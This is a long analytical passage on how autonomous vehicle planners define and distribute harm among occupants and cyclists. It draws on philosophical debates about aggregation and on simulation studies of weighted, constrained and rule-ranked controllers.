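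The outcome is worth 1 to Bob if he is unhurt, 0.5 if he hits the fence and 0 if he hits the stationary car. Suppose the manufacturer gave the car only two options, steering into the fence or doing nothing. If the default is that Bob is unhurt, the car harmed him, because steering into the fence caused his injury. It did not "strictly" harm him, because doing nothing would have been worse. But Bob says he could have steered around the stationary car if the system had alerted him. If he is right, and alerting him counts as a third option, the car did strictly harm him. Whether the car strictly harmed Bob therefore depends partly on which options the designer let it consider.

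The choice of default matters just as much. In the cyclist example, if waiting behind the cyclist is the default action, waiting counts as harmless under the definition by Richens and colleagues, even if a lorry runs into the back of the car. Beckers and colleagues make the same objection using the example of a doctor who follows the guidelines and prescribes a drug that causes a rare allergic reaction. Prescribing the drug was the default action, so it counts as harmless under that definition, although the drug clearly harmed the patient.

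A default level of utility avoids this problem, but somebody has to set it. *Quantifying Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) gives the example of a $100 restaurant bill where the customary tip is $20. A customer with $30 in cash maximises the waiter's utility by handing over all of it, but any tip of $20 or more causes no harm. Where nobody expects a tip, leaving nothing causes no harm either. Likewise, a passenger who was promised arrival by nine can claim that waiting behind the cyclist harms them if it makes them late. Without that promise, the car has only failed to benefit them.

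Richens and colleagues object that this definition is too hard to compute except in simple causal models, a serious drawback for software that scores thousands of candidate paths. Beckers and colleagues expect that models for judging harm will usually be small, which seems more plausible for an inquiry after a crash than for a planner on the road. Both definitions also need a causal model, because nobody can observe what would have happened if the same car had acted differently at the same moment.

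### Total harm and the worst share

The table below gives invented expected harms for the cyclist example, in arbitrary units, with an uninjured person as the baseline. Waiting (P) is the most dangerous option for the occupants, because a car that crawls behind a bicycle may be hit from behind. To keep the sums simple, all of that danger falls on one passenger in the back row.

| | P: wait | Q: pass later, 1.5 m | R: pass now, 0.6 m |
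|---|---|---|---|
| Expected harm to the occupants | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Expected harm to the cyclist | 0.05 | 0.25 | 3.00 |
| Total | 0.45 | 0.50 | 3.10 |
| Worst individual share | 0.40 | 0.25 | 3.00 |
| Mean satisfaction, five occupants | 3.8 | 6.2 | 8.6 |

Maximising the five occupants' satisfaction selects R, the close pass. Minimising total harm selects P. Minimising the largest individual share of harm selects Q, the later pass. A car told to minimise harm therefore also needs a rule for how to distribute it.

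The result of the worst-share rule depends on how the risk is divided among people. If the occupants' danger were spread evenly over the five of them, each would bear 0.08 for P, while the worst share for Q would still be the cyclist's 0.25. The rule would then select P, even though the totals are unchanged. A designer who treats the occupants as a single party will therefore get a different answer from one who counts each person separately.

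Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor (2017) give a starker case in *The Ethical Knob*. If a car keeps going, it kills a pedestrian with probability 0.9. If it swerves, it kills each of three passers-by with probability 0.6. The expected number of deaths is 0.9 if the car keeps going and 1.8 if it swerves, so a car that minimises expected deaths keeps going. A car that minimises the highest risk to any one person swerves instead, because swerving lowers that risk from 0.9 to 0.6.

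Contissa and colleagues find the second answer counterintuitive because someone who didn't know which of the four people they were would have a 45% chance of dying if the car swerved and a 22.5% chance if it kept going. They think the worst-share rule is more defensible when the injuries are certain but differ in severity, as in a choice between one person losing the use of both legs and three people each losing the use of one leg.

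*Ethical Considerations for a Decision Making System for Autonomous Vehicles* (Millan-Blanquel, Veres and Purshouse, 2020) describes a worst-off rule for crashes proposed by the philosopher Derek Leben. The algorithm estimates each person's chance of survival under each manoeuvre and looks for the manoeuvre that gives the worst-off person the highest chance. If several tie, it compares the next lowest chances, and if they still tie, it chooses at random.

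Beckers and colleagues suggest something in between. They add up everyone's harm, then add a penalty if the average harm to any listed group exceeds the overall average by more than a set margin. Suppose the margin is 0.2, the penalty is 0.1, and each person counts as a group. For P, the average over the five occupants and the cyclist is 0.075. The passenger's 0.40 exceeds that by more than the margin, so the total rises from 0.45 to 0.55. For Q, the average is about 0.083 and nobody's share is more than 0.25, so there is no penalty and the total stays at 0.50, lower than P's. If the list contains only cyclists, P gets no penalty and has the lower total. The designer still has to decide in advance which groups deserve this protection.

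### Can many small benefits outweigh one grave harm?

A planner that combines satisfaction and harm into one score needs an exchange rate between them. Moving from Q to R gives each of the five occupants an average of 2.4 more points of satisfaction and adds 2.60 to total harm. If one point of satisfaction offsets 0.05 units of harm, the gain for five occupants doesn't justify the close pass. The gain for 22 bus passengers with the same preferences would, if the harms stayed the same. A lower rate only raises the number of passengers required.

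The philosopher T. M. Scanlon rejects adding up many people's small losses to outweigh one person's serious harm. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), he imagines a technician, Jones, who is trapped under equipment in a television station and receiving painful electric shocks. Rescuing him at once would interrupt a World Cup match that many people are watching. Scanlon argues that the station should rescue him however many viewers there are, because each viewer would miss only part of a match, which is far less serious than what Jones is suffering. For Scanlon, a principle must be one that nobody could reasonably reject, and he considers only the objections that people could raise as individuals.

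Alastair Norcross, another philosopher, replies that most people already accept that small benefits add up. In *Comparing harms* (1997), he asks whether killing one innocent person could be permissible if it ended a vast number of minor headaches. Norcross (1998), in *Great harms from small benefits grow*, argues for a related conclusion in two steps:

1. It is better that one person die than that five million people each run a one in a million risk of dying, since five of them would die on average.
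2. It is better that five million people each run that risk than that they all suffer a headache. People accept about as much risk when they drive out to buy headache pills.

It follows that it is better for one person to die than for five million people to have headaches. Speed limits are an everyday example, since a lower limit would save lives but most people oppose it because it would be inconvenient. *Speed Limits, Human Lives, and Convenience* (1998) defends this comparison against criticism from Michael Ridge.

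Beckers and colleagues question the two steps. Norcross supports the first with the example of a city exposed to a poisonous gas, but people tend to exaggerate small risks that are new and frightening. He supports the second with the example of driving, a familiar risk that people treat as almost zero. On this view, people are judging a different risk in each step, so the steps can't be combined into one argument.

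That may explain the judgements, but it doesn't show that they are right. In another of their examples, a car that drives at the speed limit has a one in a million chance of a fatal crash, and driving at 80% of the limit halves that chance. If a quick, safe trip has a utility of 1, a slower one 0.9 and a death −1,000,000, the expected utility is about 0 at the limit and 0.4 at the lower speed, but people still prefer the faster car. Beckers and colleagues can reproduce this preference by treating a chance of 1 in 2 million as zero. A planner that did the same across millions of trips would ignore deaths that its own figures predict.

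Gregory Keating, a legal scholar, accepts part of each position. In *Pricelessness and Life* (2005), he agrees that people must trade lives against other goods, even "mere convenience". But in *Principles of risk imposition and the priority of avoiding harm*, he argues that avoiding serious injury takes priority over providing benefits. He bases this priority on autonomy, because a serious injury, unlike most lost benefits, gets in the way of almost anything a person might want to do.

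Ride comfort is a hard case for both views. Suppose a softer braking setting spares each passenger a jolt but adds a 1 in 10 million chance per trip of killing a pedestrian. Over 10 million trips, it prevents 10 million jolts and kills one person on average. Someone who adds up benefits will approve the setting if 10 million jolts are together worse than one death, and more trips will then make the net benefit larger. Someone who compares the pedestrian's death with a single passenger's jolt will reject it. But the same comparison would also rule out driving to the cinema, since some of those trips kill people too.

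A follower of Scanlon can avoid that result by comparing people's prospects before the trip, when each pedestrian faces only a tiny risk. The same approach helps in assessing Norcross's speed-limit analogy. Most people who face the risk of faster traffic also get to travel faster, so each can reasonably accept both. But a pedestrian who never rides in automated cars gets nothing from softer braking, and the cyclist gets nothing from the close pass. The analogy is therefore weakest where one group gets the comfort and another bears the risk, as is usual when passengers' preferences affect how a car responds to people outside it.

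### A limit for each person

Under a mixed rule, the planner rejects any manoeuvre *m* whose expected harm *H*ⱼ(*m*) to any affected person *j* exceeds a limit *L*, then picks the remaining manoeuvre with the highest mean user satisfaction. This avoids having to set how much satisfaction would offset a given harm in every decision.

| Limit on each person's expected harm | Manoeuvres allowed | Manoeuvre selected |
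|---|---|---|
| Below 0.25 | none | needs a fallback rule |
| 0.25 to just under 0.40 | Q | Q |
| 0.40 to just under 3.00 | P and Q | Q |
| 3.00 or more | P, Q and R | R |

A limit of 1.00 rules out the close pass, however many passengers are in a hurry. The rule is similar to the threshold on the safety score in the previous section, but it protects each person separately, including those in the car. A limit of 0.30 rules out waiting, because of the passenger in the back row.

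Richens and colleagues instead use a penalty for harm. If a planner subtracts λ times the harm from the sum of everyone's utility, enough satisfied users can outweigh the penalty, whatever λ is. This problem doesn't arise in their model, which has only one user, but it would in a shared car.

A limit for each person also has gaps. It does not cap the total, so it allows a pass that exposes ten cyclists to 0.25 each but rules out one that exposes a single cyclist to 1.10. It also applies to one manoeuvre at a time, so a cyclist passed by forty cars on the way to work accumulates forty small risks, each within the limit. A designer could add a limit on total harm, and a regulator could set *L* with repeated exposure in mind.

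The closest formal model comes from outside driving. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (2024) studies software that narrows the answers an expert may choose from. The software causes harm when the expert would have been right without it but gets the answer wrong with it. The method looks for all the settings that keep the average harm below a limit the user chooses.

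This average covers all cases, so it can stay low while a few people bear most of the harm. To prevent that, a vehicle would need a separate bound for each person. Past data alone also can't establish what would have happened otherwise, so estimating or bounding the harm requires further assumptions. For a car, a simulator that predicts what the cyclist would have done if the car had waited would supply those assumptions.

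### Who should choose the level of protection

Minimising harm also requires deciding whether everyone's harm counts equally. Contissa and colleagues propose letting the passenger decide this for unavoidable accidents, using an "Ethical Knob" that runs from altruistic through impartial to egoistic. In the continuous version, the passenger's life gets a weight *x* and a third party's life gets 1 − *x*. The car multiplies each weight by that person's probability of death and chooses the action with the lower result.

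Suppose *x* is 0.6, swerving would kill the passenger with probability 0.5, and keeping straight would kill a pedestrian with probability 0.7. Swerving scores 0.30 (0.6 × 0.5) and keeping straight scores 0.28 (0.4 × 0.7), so the car keeps straight, although an impartial car would swerve because swerving is less likely to kill someone.

The knob would also affect ordinary driving. With the harms in the cyclist example, the car waits if *x* is below about 0.57, passes later if *x* is between 0.57 and 0.95, and makes the close pass if *x* is higher. A passenger need value their own safety only a third more than the cyclist's for the car to pass later instead of waiting, which raises the cyclist's expected harm from 0.05 to 0.25. For the car to make the close pass, the passenger must value their own safety about 18 times as much as the cyclist's.

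The main argument for the knob is a legal one. Contissa and colleagues think that a human driver who saves their own life by sacrificing a pedestrian may be able to plead necessity. A programmer who makes the same choice in advance isn't in danger, so may not have that defence. The knob gives the choice back to someone whose life is at stake. They add that people may refuse to buy cars that are always impartial, and would then miss out on the general safety gains of automation.

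Contissa and colleagues also see the danger of extreme settings. A passenger who values their own life 99 times as much as a stranger's would have the car kill a pedestrian for certain rather than accept a 2% risk of their own death. Contissa and colleagues want the law to limit how selfish a setting can be, and they expect selfish users to pay higher insurance premiums. A manufacturer whose knob allowed an illegal setting would also be liable. These measures don't settle who controls the knob in a car with five occupants, where a parent and a stranger may want different settings.

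In *No Ethics Settings for Autonomous Vehicles*, Bracanović argues that passengers who choose a selfish setting use other people merely as a means to their own survival, and that such a setting will probably increase the number of deaths. He draws the second point from Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller, who describe personal settings as a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose the selfish setting cuts a user's own risk by 1 unit but adds 3 units of risk, spread over everybody else. Each user does better by choosing it, whatever the others do. But if they all choose it, each user's risk falls by 1 unit and rises by 3, a net increase of 2.

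Gogoll and Müller therefore want the state to impose one setting on all cars, with the maxim "Minimize the harm for all people affected!" However, the maxim doesn't specify how to distribute the harm. In the cyclist example, it selects P if it means minimising the total harm and Q if it means minimising the largest share.

Bracanović objects to a mandatory setting too, because the state would make a moral decision on people's behalf and would still sacrifice some people to save others. A majority vote would not make this right. He compares such a setting to killing a healthy patient to give five others the organs. Even someone who cares only about the number of lives saved has reason to reject that practice, since it would make people afraid of hospitals. Cars that might sacrifice their own passengers could cause similar fear.

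The hospital comparison is weaker than it looks, because road users already impose risks on each other and a patient who came in for tests does not. Beckers and colleagues can also distinguish the two cases by choosing a suitable default. If the default is everyone's current state of health, taking the patient's organs harms the patient and leaving the patient alone harms nobody.

Bracanović proposes having no ethics settings, meaning no programmed rule for choosing one life over another. A car can do without such a rule, but its planner still has to determine how much room to leave a cyclist. Any method for doing so will distribute risk between the people inside the car and those outside it.

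Some proposals combine personal choice with common rules. Millan-Blanquel and colleagues would let users choose among six ethical theories, including egoism and altruism, within legal limits. The choice would take effect only when the car can't avoid a collision. Under the mixed rule, the state instead sets a limit on each person's risk, and users choose whatever ride they like within it. This only partly solves the prisoner's dilemma, since users could still make small selfish choices below the limit, but it caps the damage those choices can do.

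Without a common rule, competition may decide whether cars put their occupants first. In *Autonomous Vehicles, Business Ethics, and Risk Distribution in Hybrid Traffic*, Berkey argues that fairness forbids cars that systematically favour their own occupants. Early automated cars will probably belong to richer people, so such cars would shift risk onto poorer people in ordinary ones. In one of his cases, a car can either stay in its lane, which has about a 90% chance of sending a bus carrying 31 people over a cliff, or drive into a wall, which has about a 10% chance of killing its only occupant. Berkey thinks that every manufacturer has a duty not to be the first to sell a car that always protects its occupants, but that once one has done so, the others are probably permitted to follow.

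## Simulation tests of weighted, constrained and ordered controllers

A manufacturer may decide that its cars should never put cyclists at risk for a passenger's sake, but it still has to build a controller that follows that rule in traffic. Researchers usually test new controllers in simulation, where crashes hurt nobody and they can rerun the same traffic with different weights. A single run can show that a controller is able to break a limit, but even thousands of runs without a violation don't rule out that possibility.

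### Learning one passenger's weights

In the simulations by Mo and colleagues, the car shares a straight three-lane highway with 18 other vehicles. Crash risk always has half of the total weight, and the passenger's preferences have the other half. Learning changes only how the passenger's half is divided among three penalties: for driving below top speed, for accelerating or swerving hard, and for motion sickness.

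Sickness builds up over time, so the planner can't calculate it from the car's current acceleration alone. It uses a published model that predicts the passenger's sickness on a scale from 0 (no symptoms) to 10 (vomiting). The model has settings for low, medium and high susceptibility, and the planner is given the right one in advance.

Each of the three passengers is a formula for an emotion score. Alice's score is the car's speed. Bob's is the speed minus penalties for acceleration, swerving and sickness. Zoey's also rises with speed while her sickness is below 1, but once it reaches 1, her score is −1,000 times her sickness level. Mo and colleagues included this sudden drop to test whether a smooth weighted sum could handle it.

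Each passenger rode alone at each level of susceptibility, which makes nine scenarios. In each one, the car drove 256 learning episodes of up to a minute. After every eight episodes, the software compared pairs of episodes, noted which had the higher average emotion score, and adjusted the weights to fit. It assumed that the passenger prefers episode *a* to episode *b* with probability

e^*U*(*a*) / (e^*U*(*a*) + e^*U*(*b*)),

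where *U* is minus the weighted sum of an episode's three costs. The researchers then compared the learned weights with the starting weights, which were one third each, on four episodes that they had kept out of the learning.

| Passenger and susceptibility | Weight on speed | Weight on sickness | Weight on acceleration | Mean emotion, starting → learned weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice, low | 0.865 | 0.098 | 0.037 | 17.343 → 18.815 |
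| Alice, medium | 0.983 | 0.003 | 0.014 | 19.822 → 20.071 |
| Alice, high | 0.973 | 0.003 | 0.024 | 17.942 → 19.839 |
| Bob, low | 0.135 | 0.806 | 0.059 | 15.433 → 15.486 |
| Bob, medium | 0.200 | 0.648 | 0.152 | 15.846 → 15.095 |
| Bob, high | 0.550 | 0.027 | 0.423 | 13.781 → 14.089 |
| Zoey, low | 0.874 | 0.093 | 0.032 | 0.693 → 0.761 |
| Zoey, medium | 0.823 | 0.087 | 0.090 | 0.747 → 0.756 |
| Zoey, high | 0.610 | 0.059 | 0.331 | 0.746 → −33.250 |

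Mean emotion rose in seven of the nine scenarios, but some of these gains are fragile. For Alice at low and medium susceptibility, the average rose even though only one episode in four improved. Bob did worse at medium susceptibility because he lost about 4.3 points in one episode.

The weights are also hard to interpret. Bob dislikes sickness equally in all three of his scenarios, yet the weight on sickness is 0.806 when he rarely feels ill and 0.027 when he feels ill easily. Hard acceleration causes sickness, so a penalty on acceleration can partly substitute for a penalty on sickness, and the comparisons don't separate the two. Mo and colleagues repeated the experiment without the acceleration penalty and then without the sickness penalty. Each simpler version gave the highest mean emotion in four scenarios, and the full version did so in only one.

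### The passenger with a threshold

Zoey's result at high susceptibility comes from one episode. Her sickness reached 1.079 and stayed at or above the threshold of 1 for 7.75 seconds, which lowered that episode's mean emotion to −135.207 and the average of all four to −33.250. In the other three episodes, her sickness peaked between 0.750 and 0.864. The size of the drop depends on the arbitrary figure of 1,000 in her formula. Crossing the threshold is still a real failure, because she stayed below it in all four episodes with the starting weights.

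The published weights show that learning greatly reduced the planner's penalty for making Zoey ill, relative to its penalty for slowing down. The sickness penalty rises by about 0.76 as her sickness goes from 0.75 to 1. With the learned weights, a moment above the threshold is penalised as much as slowing from 18.9 to 15.9 metres per second, whereas with the starting weights it would have been penalised as much as slowing from 18.9 to 2.4.

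The form of the feedback probably contributed, because each comparison records which episode was better but not by how much. When an episode with a mean of −135 loses to an ordinary one, the data record the same result as when an episode with a mean of 0.74 loses to one with 0.75, so they don't distinguish a disastrous episode from a slightly worse one.

The planner has no hard constraint that keeps predicted sickness below 1. Such a constraint would enforce the threshold directly, but it would still fail if the sickness model were wrong about the passenger. It would also slow the car down for no benefit when the passenger is someone like Alice, who doesn't mind feeling ill.

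### Collisions, overrides and broken limits

The car had no collisions in 2,304 learning episodes and 1,188 evaluation episodes. The safety supervisor replaced the planner's command in 1.621% of learning steps, or about four quarter-second steps per minute of driving. With the learned weights, it replaced commands least often for Bob at high susceptibility (0.625% of steps) and most often for Alice at high susceptibility (4.271%).

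Alice's results suggest that crash risk can rise even when its weight is fixed. In her high-susceptibility episodes, the shortest time to collision averaged 1.55 seconds, compared with 3.8 to 4.5 seconds in Bob's three scenarios. The weight on crash risk hadn't changed, but nearly all of the passenger's half of the weighting had gone to speed. The evidence is thin, since her average was 3.46 seconds at medium susceptibility with the same preferences, and with only four episodes the difference could be due to chance.

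On 34 learning steps and 15 evaluation steps, none of the supervisor's alternative commands passed its checks. No crash followed, but Mo and colleagues warn against treating the absence of crashes as a guarantee.

The car also exceeded its motion limits on 106 steps. On 90 of them, the solver had failed to find a plan, so the car used a fallback that held its speed and steered it to face straight down the road. On the other 16, the supervisor had taken over. The highest sideways acceleration was 11.706 m/s², against a limit of 2.2 m/s². The planner enforces that limit, but the fallback and the supervisor don't.

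A sideways acceleration of 11.7 m/s² is greater than gravity, and ordinary tyres can't usually provide that much grip, so a real car would probably have slid. The simulated car stayed on its path because its motion model includes steering geometry but not the tyres. The collision-free results therefore include at least one manoeuvre that most real cars couldn't perform. Mo and colleagues say that both backup mechanisms need the same limits as the planner before the controller goes into a vehicle.

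### Sudden switches between manoeuvres

Suryana and colleagues based their overtaking simulation on a real case involving a Tesla. The simulation assigns weights to a policymaker, a driver and a cyclist. When the score of the current path drops below 0.7, the software compares its four options.

The researchers varied the weights and mapped which manoeuvre each set of weights produced. A heavy weight on the driver favours the small-gap pass, a heavy weight on the cyclist favours the large-gap pass, and a heavy weight on the policymaker favours staying behind. The regions on the map have sharp borders, where a tiny change in the weights changes the manoeuvre.

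Any weighted sum over a short list of options behaves like this. The scores change gradually with the weights, but the car has to pick one option, and it switches when another scores better. In the cyclist example with five occupants, the switch comes between safety weights of 0.25 and 0.26, so an engineer who tests the car only at 0.26 would have no warning of the close pass.

Suryana and colleagues tried to prevent designers from ignoring anyone by multiplying every total by a "balance" factor, which shrinks as the weights become less equal and reaches zero if anyone's weight is zero. But for a given set of weights, the factor is the same for all four options, so it can't change which one is chosen. It may discourage designers from choosing lopsided weights, but it doesn't protect the cyclist if they do.

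The study does not compare its results with human judgement, and its scene contains one car, one cyclist and no oncoming traffic. The abrupt switching follows from the mathematics and should also occur on busier roads, but equal weights may not lead to the small-gap pass there.

### The crash rates that older rewards would accept

The weight a designer puts on crashes implies a crash rate they would accept. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, calculated this rate for published research on reinforcement learning, in which software learns to drive by trial and error. A reward function rates the software's driving, typically by adding up weighted scores for progress, collisions and other factors.

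Researchers surveyed 19 papers and examined ten closely. For nine of the ten, they could estimate the total reward for a car that stays parked, a car that crashes halfway to its destination and a car that arrives. Seven of the nine reward functions scored the crash higher than staying parked.

They then calculated how often a car could crash before staying parked became the better choice. Suppose a 1-kilometre trip earns 100 points for arriving, 0 for staying parked and −900 for crashing halfway. Driving and staying parked score the same on average if the car arrives nine times for every crash, or crashes once every 9.5 kilometres. To allow no more than one crash per 100,000 kilometres, the designer would have to set the penalty at about 10 million points.

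Under even the strictest of the nine reward functions, a car could crash 2,000 times as often as the researchers estimate drunk Americans aged 16 and 17 do and still be acceptable. The estimate is rough because it multiplies the rate of police-reported crashes by 37 to allow for alcohol. One of the papers also dealt with a racing game, where crashes matter less. The gap is large enough to allow for both problems.

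Mild penalties are useful early in training, because software that still crashes constantly may respond to a severe penalty by learning never to move. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the driving improves, so that the final objective still reflects a level of risk people would accept.

How researchers chose the weights also helps explain the results. All eight teams that described their process had adjusted the rewards by trial and error until the software drove well enough. This can catch bad behaviour only in the situations a team tests. The rewards in 13 of the 19 papers also covered driving habits as well as outcomes. One paper's rewards penalised changing lanes, for example, which would discourage a car from moving away from a pedestrian behaving unpredictably.

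These papers date from 2021 or earlier and describe research prototypes. The calculation can be done without a simulator, however, and works for any planner that adds crashes and progress into one total.

### Whose risk a planner counts

A planner that minimises risk also needs a definition of risk. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* describes risk in this kind of planning as potential harm to the automated car, given uncertainty about its surroundings. By that definition, a cyclist is a small risk because a bicycle does little damage to a car. The researchers therefore propose letting the planner take other road users' perspectives.

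*An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022), by Maximilian Geisslinger and colleagues at the Technical University of Munich, presents a planner meant to distribute risk fairly among all road users. The team designed it to follow 20 recommendations from a European Commission expert group, and believes it is the first planner that both follows them and works in a wide range of traffic situations. According to Suryana and colleagues, its risk and cost functions combine several ethical considerations.

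Suryana's team also cites a critique by Kirchmair and Paulo, who find it unclear how designers of such planners choose the ethical principles, how they settle conflicts between them, and whether the results fit the law. For example, suppose a planner combines total harm with the largest individual share of harm. With the harm figures in the cyclist example, the car waits if the largest share gets less than a quarter of the weight, and passes later if it gets more. Someone has to choose the weight, because the idea of fairness doesn't determine it.

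### Learning preferences without reversing a rule

Zoey's case shows how learning can erode a limit that exists only as a weight. One alternative is to restrict what the software can learn. *A Safe Preference Learning Approach for Personalization with Applications to Autonomous Vehicles* (Karagulle, Aréchiga and colleagues, 2023) centers on such a restriction, under which no set of learned weights can rank a drive that breaks a traffic rule above one that obeys it.

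The method builds on the margins of signal temporal logic, which are negative when a drive breaks a rule. It multiplies each margin by a positive weight that represents a person's preferences, and the smallest product is the drive's score. Because the weights are positive, a negative margin always stays negative. The table shows this calculation for three made-up drives and two rules.

| Drive | Clearance margin, m | Speed margin, m/s | Score with weights 1 and 1 | Score with weights 1 and 0.2 |
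|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.4 | 3 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Y | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Z | −0.1 | 5 | −0.1 | −0.1 |

The weights determine whether X or Y ranks first, but Z always comes last. If a passenger says they prefer a rolling stop to a full one, the software can't match that answer, so it looks for weights that fit as many of the other answers as possible.

The researchers, from the University of Michigan and the Toyota Research Institute, ran a pilot study with eight people aged 25 to 35. Each person saw 50 pairs of simulated drives up to a stop sign and 50 pairs up to a pedestrian on a crossing, and chose the drive they preferred from each pair. All the drives obeyed the rules. The software learned from 35 of each 50 pairs and predicted the choices in the other 15, over ten random splits.

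The method with the safety property correctly predicted 77.0% of choices at the stop sign and 91.4% at the crossing. Of two standard methods without that property, a Bradley–Terry model scored 75.7% and 88.4%, and a support vector machine scored 76.7% and 88.7%. In this small study, requiring the safety property did not reduce accuracy. All the methods did worse with participants who answered inconsistently when shown the same stop-sign pairs twice.

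Karagulle and colleagues also tested whether each method would choose a drive that obeyed the stop-sign rule over one that broke it. Their own method did so in every pair, which it is mathematically guaranteed to do. The Bradley–Terry model did so in 40% of pairs and the support vector machine in 31%. These figures rose to 87% and 100% when the training data included 50 examples of rule-breaking drives, so much of the original gap came from the lack of such examples. Even with them, neither standard method guarantees the result for every pair. The comparison used one participant's data.

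The guarantee covers only written rules, and it provides little assurance in emergencies where every option breaks a rule. Suppose one manoeuvre leaves a cyclist 0.1 metres too little room and another exceeds the speed limit by 0.3 metres per second. With both weights set to 1, the scores are −0.1 and −0.3, so the car crowds the cyclist. Lowering the speed-limit weight to 0.2 changes the second score to −0.06, so the car speeds instead. The passenger's tastes then decide which rule the car breaks. A ranking of the rules that takes precedence over the learned weights would prevent this.

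The method also works poorly for rules that can't be met by degrees, such as a rule to stop. Even a perfect stop has a margin of zero, so the researchers had to replace that part of the formula with a yes-or-no check. They had not yet used the learned weights to control a car, even in simulation.

### A ranking that emerges from weights

Strict priority guarantees the right order in theory, but a solver can still produce a poor plan. Most solvers improve a plan through small changes and stop when no small change helps. The first step of the step-by-step method considers only the top rule. If that step leads to a plan in which the car waits behind stopped traffic, the later steps may be unable to reach a better plan in the next lane.

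In *Lexicographic Descent*, Penlington, Zanardi and colleagues at ETH Zürich keep all the rules in one weighted sum from the start and gradually shrink the weights of the lower rules while the solver runs. The lower rules can guide the search early on, and the ranking becomes strict in the limit. The team proved that the method ends up at plans where no small change reduces violations of the top rule, the same guarantee the step-by-step method gives.

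How fast the weights shrink strongly affects whether the method finds the best answer. In a test problem with two rules and 10,000 random starting points, the slowest schedule found it from every starting point, a faster one from 73.5% of them, and an exponential one from only 2.5%.

The driving tests used recorded traffic from Waymo's public dataset. The planner planned four seconds ahead and updated its plan every tenth of a second. It had five ranked rules: avoid collisions and keep clear of others, stay on the correct carriageway, obey the speed limit, arrive on time, and keep to the lane. The baseline was the step-by-step method with the same solver and number of solver steps. The table gives average violations.

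| | Collisions and clearance | Carriageway | Speed limit | Arrival | Lane |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 ordinary scenes, *Lexicographic Descent* | 0.00059 | 0.00003 | 0.0011 | 0.0015 | 0.0068 |
| 150 ordinary scenes, step by step | 0.0028 | 0.19 | 0.0084 | 0.19 | 0.33 |
| 15 cut-in variants, *Lexicographic Descent* | 0.0038 | 0.051 | 0.00035 | 0.26 | 0.25 |
| 15 cut-in variants, step by step | 0.000056 | 0 | 0 | 1.2 | 0.026 |

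The two methods tied in 117 of the 150 ordinary scenes. The step-by-step method's higher averages come from a few scenes, including two in which the car left the road and stopped.

In the cut-in scene, traffic is jammed in the car's lane and the lane to its right. A vehicle from the free lane on the left cuts in ahead of the car and brakes. Arriving on time ranks above keeping to the lane, so the car should move left. It did so in 14 of 15 variants with *Lexicographic Descent* and in none with the step-by-step method. Penlington and colleagues rate their method preferable in 13 variants.

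In the two exceptions, the car exceeded the speed limit by 1.15 metres per second for a fifth of a second, and the vehicle cutting in pushed it onto the shoulder. A few such cases can dominate an average. The step-by-step baseline had lower average violations of all three top rules, so a strict ranking applied to the averages would favour it. Someone who cares mainly about rare, serious violations might reasonably prefer the car that stayed in the queue.

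The weights may be part of the reason. With the weight schedule used in the driving tests, each rule outweighs the next by a factor of only about 2.2 after the 480 solver steps, and the top rule outweighs the bottom one by a factor of about 22. The ranking becomes strict only after far more steps than the planner takes, so when the planner stops, a gain on a lower rule can still outweigh a small violation of a higher one.

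The 15 variants also change the car's starting position by at most 2 metres and its speed by at most 1 metre per second, so they are essentially one scene. Still, the study supports the earlier finding by Hajieghrary and colleagues that a planner which follows the ranking exactly at each moment can do worse over a whole drive.

### Grading cars against ranked rules

A ranking can also be used to grade a controller that somebody else built. *ScenicRules* (Chang, Beyazit and colleagues, 2026) defines 19 driving rules that software can check and sorts them into seven groups, with safety-critical rules at the top and progress and passenger comfort at the bottom. Developers can reorder the groups for special cases, such as an ambulance on duty. One of its examples of conflicting rules is a Tesla that drove into the oncoming lane to avoid a large puddle, which put passenger comfort above staying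 on the correct side of the road.

The benchmark's overall error value is a weighted sum in which each broken rule has a weight of 2 to the power of the number of rules ranked below it. With three fully ranked rules, the weights are 4, 2 and 1, so breaking the top rule adds more to the error than breaking both of the others. Finite weights can reproduce a strict order here because each rule is either broken or not.

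The ranking was tested on an existing dataset in which people compared different ways of driving through 92 scenes. It agreed with the human choice in 80.9% of comparisons, compared with 78.4% for an earlier rulebook and 82.3% for a random forest trained on the human choices. Individual annotators typically agreed with the group's choice about 84% of the time, so there wasn't much room to do better.

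The test left out the rules for comfort and progress because the dataset didn't support them, so the result doesn't show how people trade comfort or speed against safety. Chang's team argues that adding these rules at the lowest priority wouldn't reduce agreement. That is plausible, but it wouldn't show whether people want them ranked there.

The fixed default ranking goes wrong in a scene where several pedestrians walk up close to the car. It favours an evasive swerve because it places clearance above predictable driving, but most annotators wanted the car to hold its course. They may have felt that the pedestrians, not the car, had closed the gap. Letting the order of the groups vary from scene to scene raised agreement to about 86%, although the team seems to have tuned and scored these orders on the same human choices.

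The wording of a rule also affects the result. By default, the rule about the correct side of the road applies to the whole car. When Chang and colleagues applied it only to the car's centre, the ranking changed in 69 comparisons and agreement fell to 78.95%.

They then tested two simple driving programs, one that follows a set path and one trained by reinforcement learning, in 200 common scenes and 27 near-accidents based on collision reports filed in California. Depending on the program and the type of scene, between 76.6% and 99.3% of runs broke at least one rule. These percentages are not crash rates, because the software searched for conditions that would cause violations and a run with one minor violation counted as a failure. The learned program had higher average error values than the path follower in common scenes but lower ones in near-accidents, so neither was better overall. Neither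 program resembles a commercial robotaxi, and the published results don't show how one would score.

### Two passengers in the same car

None of these experiments tests a controller with two occupants who want different things. Alice, Bob and Zoey never ride together. Suryana's weights represent one driver and two parties outside the car, Karagulle's software learns one person's preferences at a time, and the rules in the two studies of rankings aren't tied to individual passengers.

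The weights Mo and colleagues published allow a rough calculation of what could happen if a car averaged its passengers' learned weights and everyone on board were highly susceptible to motion sickness. When Zoey rides alone, a moment above her sickness threshold counts as much as driving 3 metres per second slower. The equivalent falls to about 1.4 metres per second with Alice beside her, and to about 0.5 with five passengers like Alice. Each added passenger like Alice therefore reduces the weight given to Zoey's sickness relative to speed, even though Zoey's own weights haven't changed.

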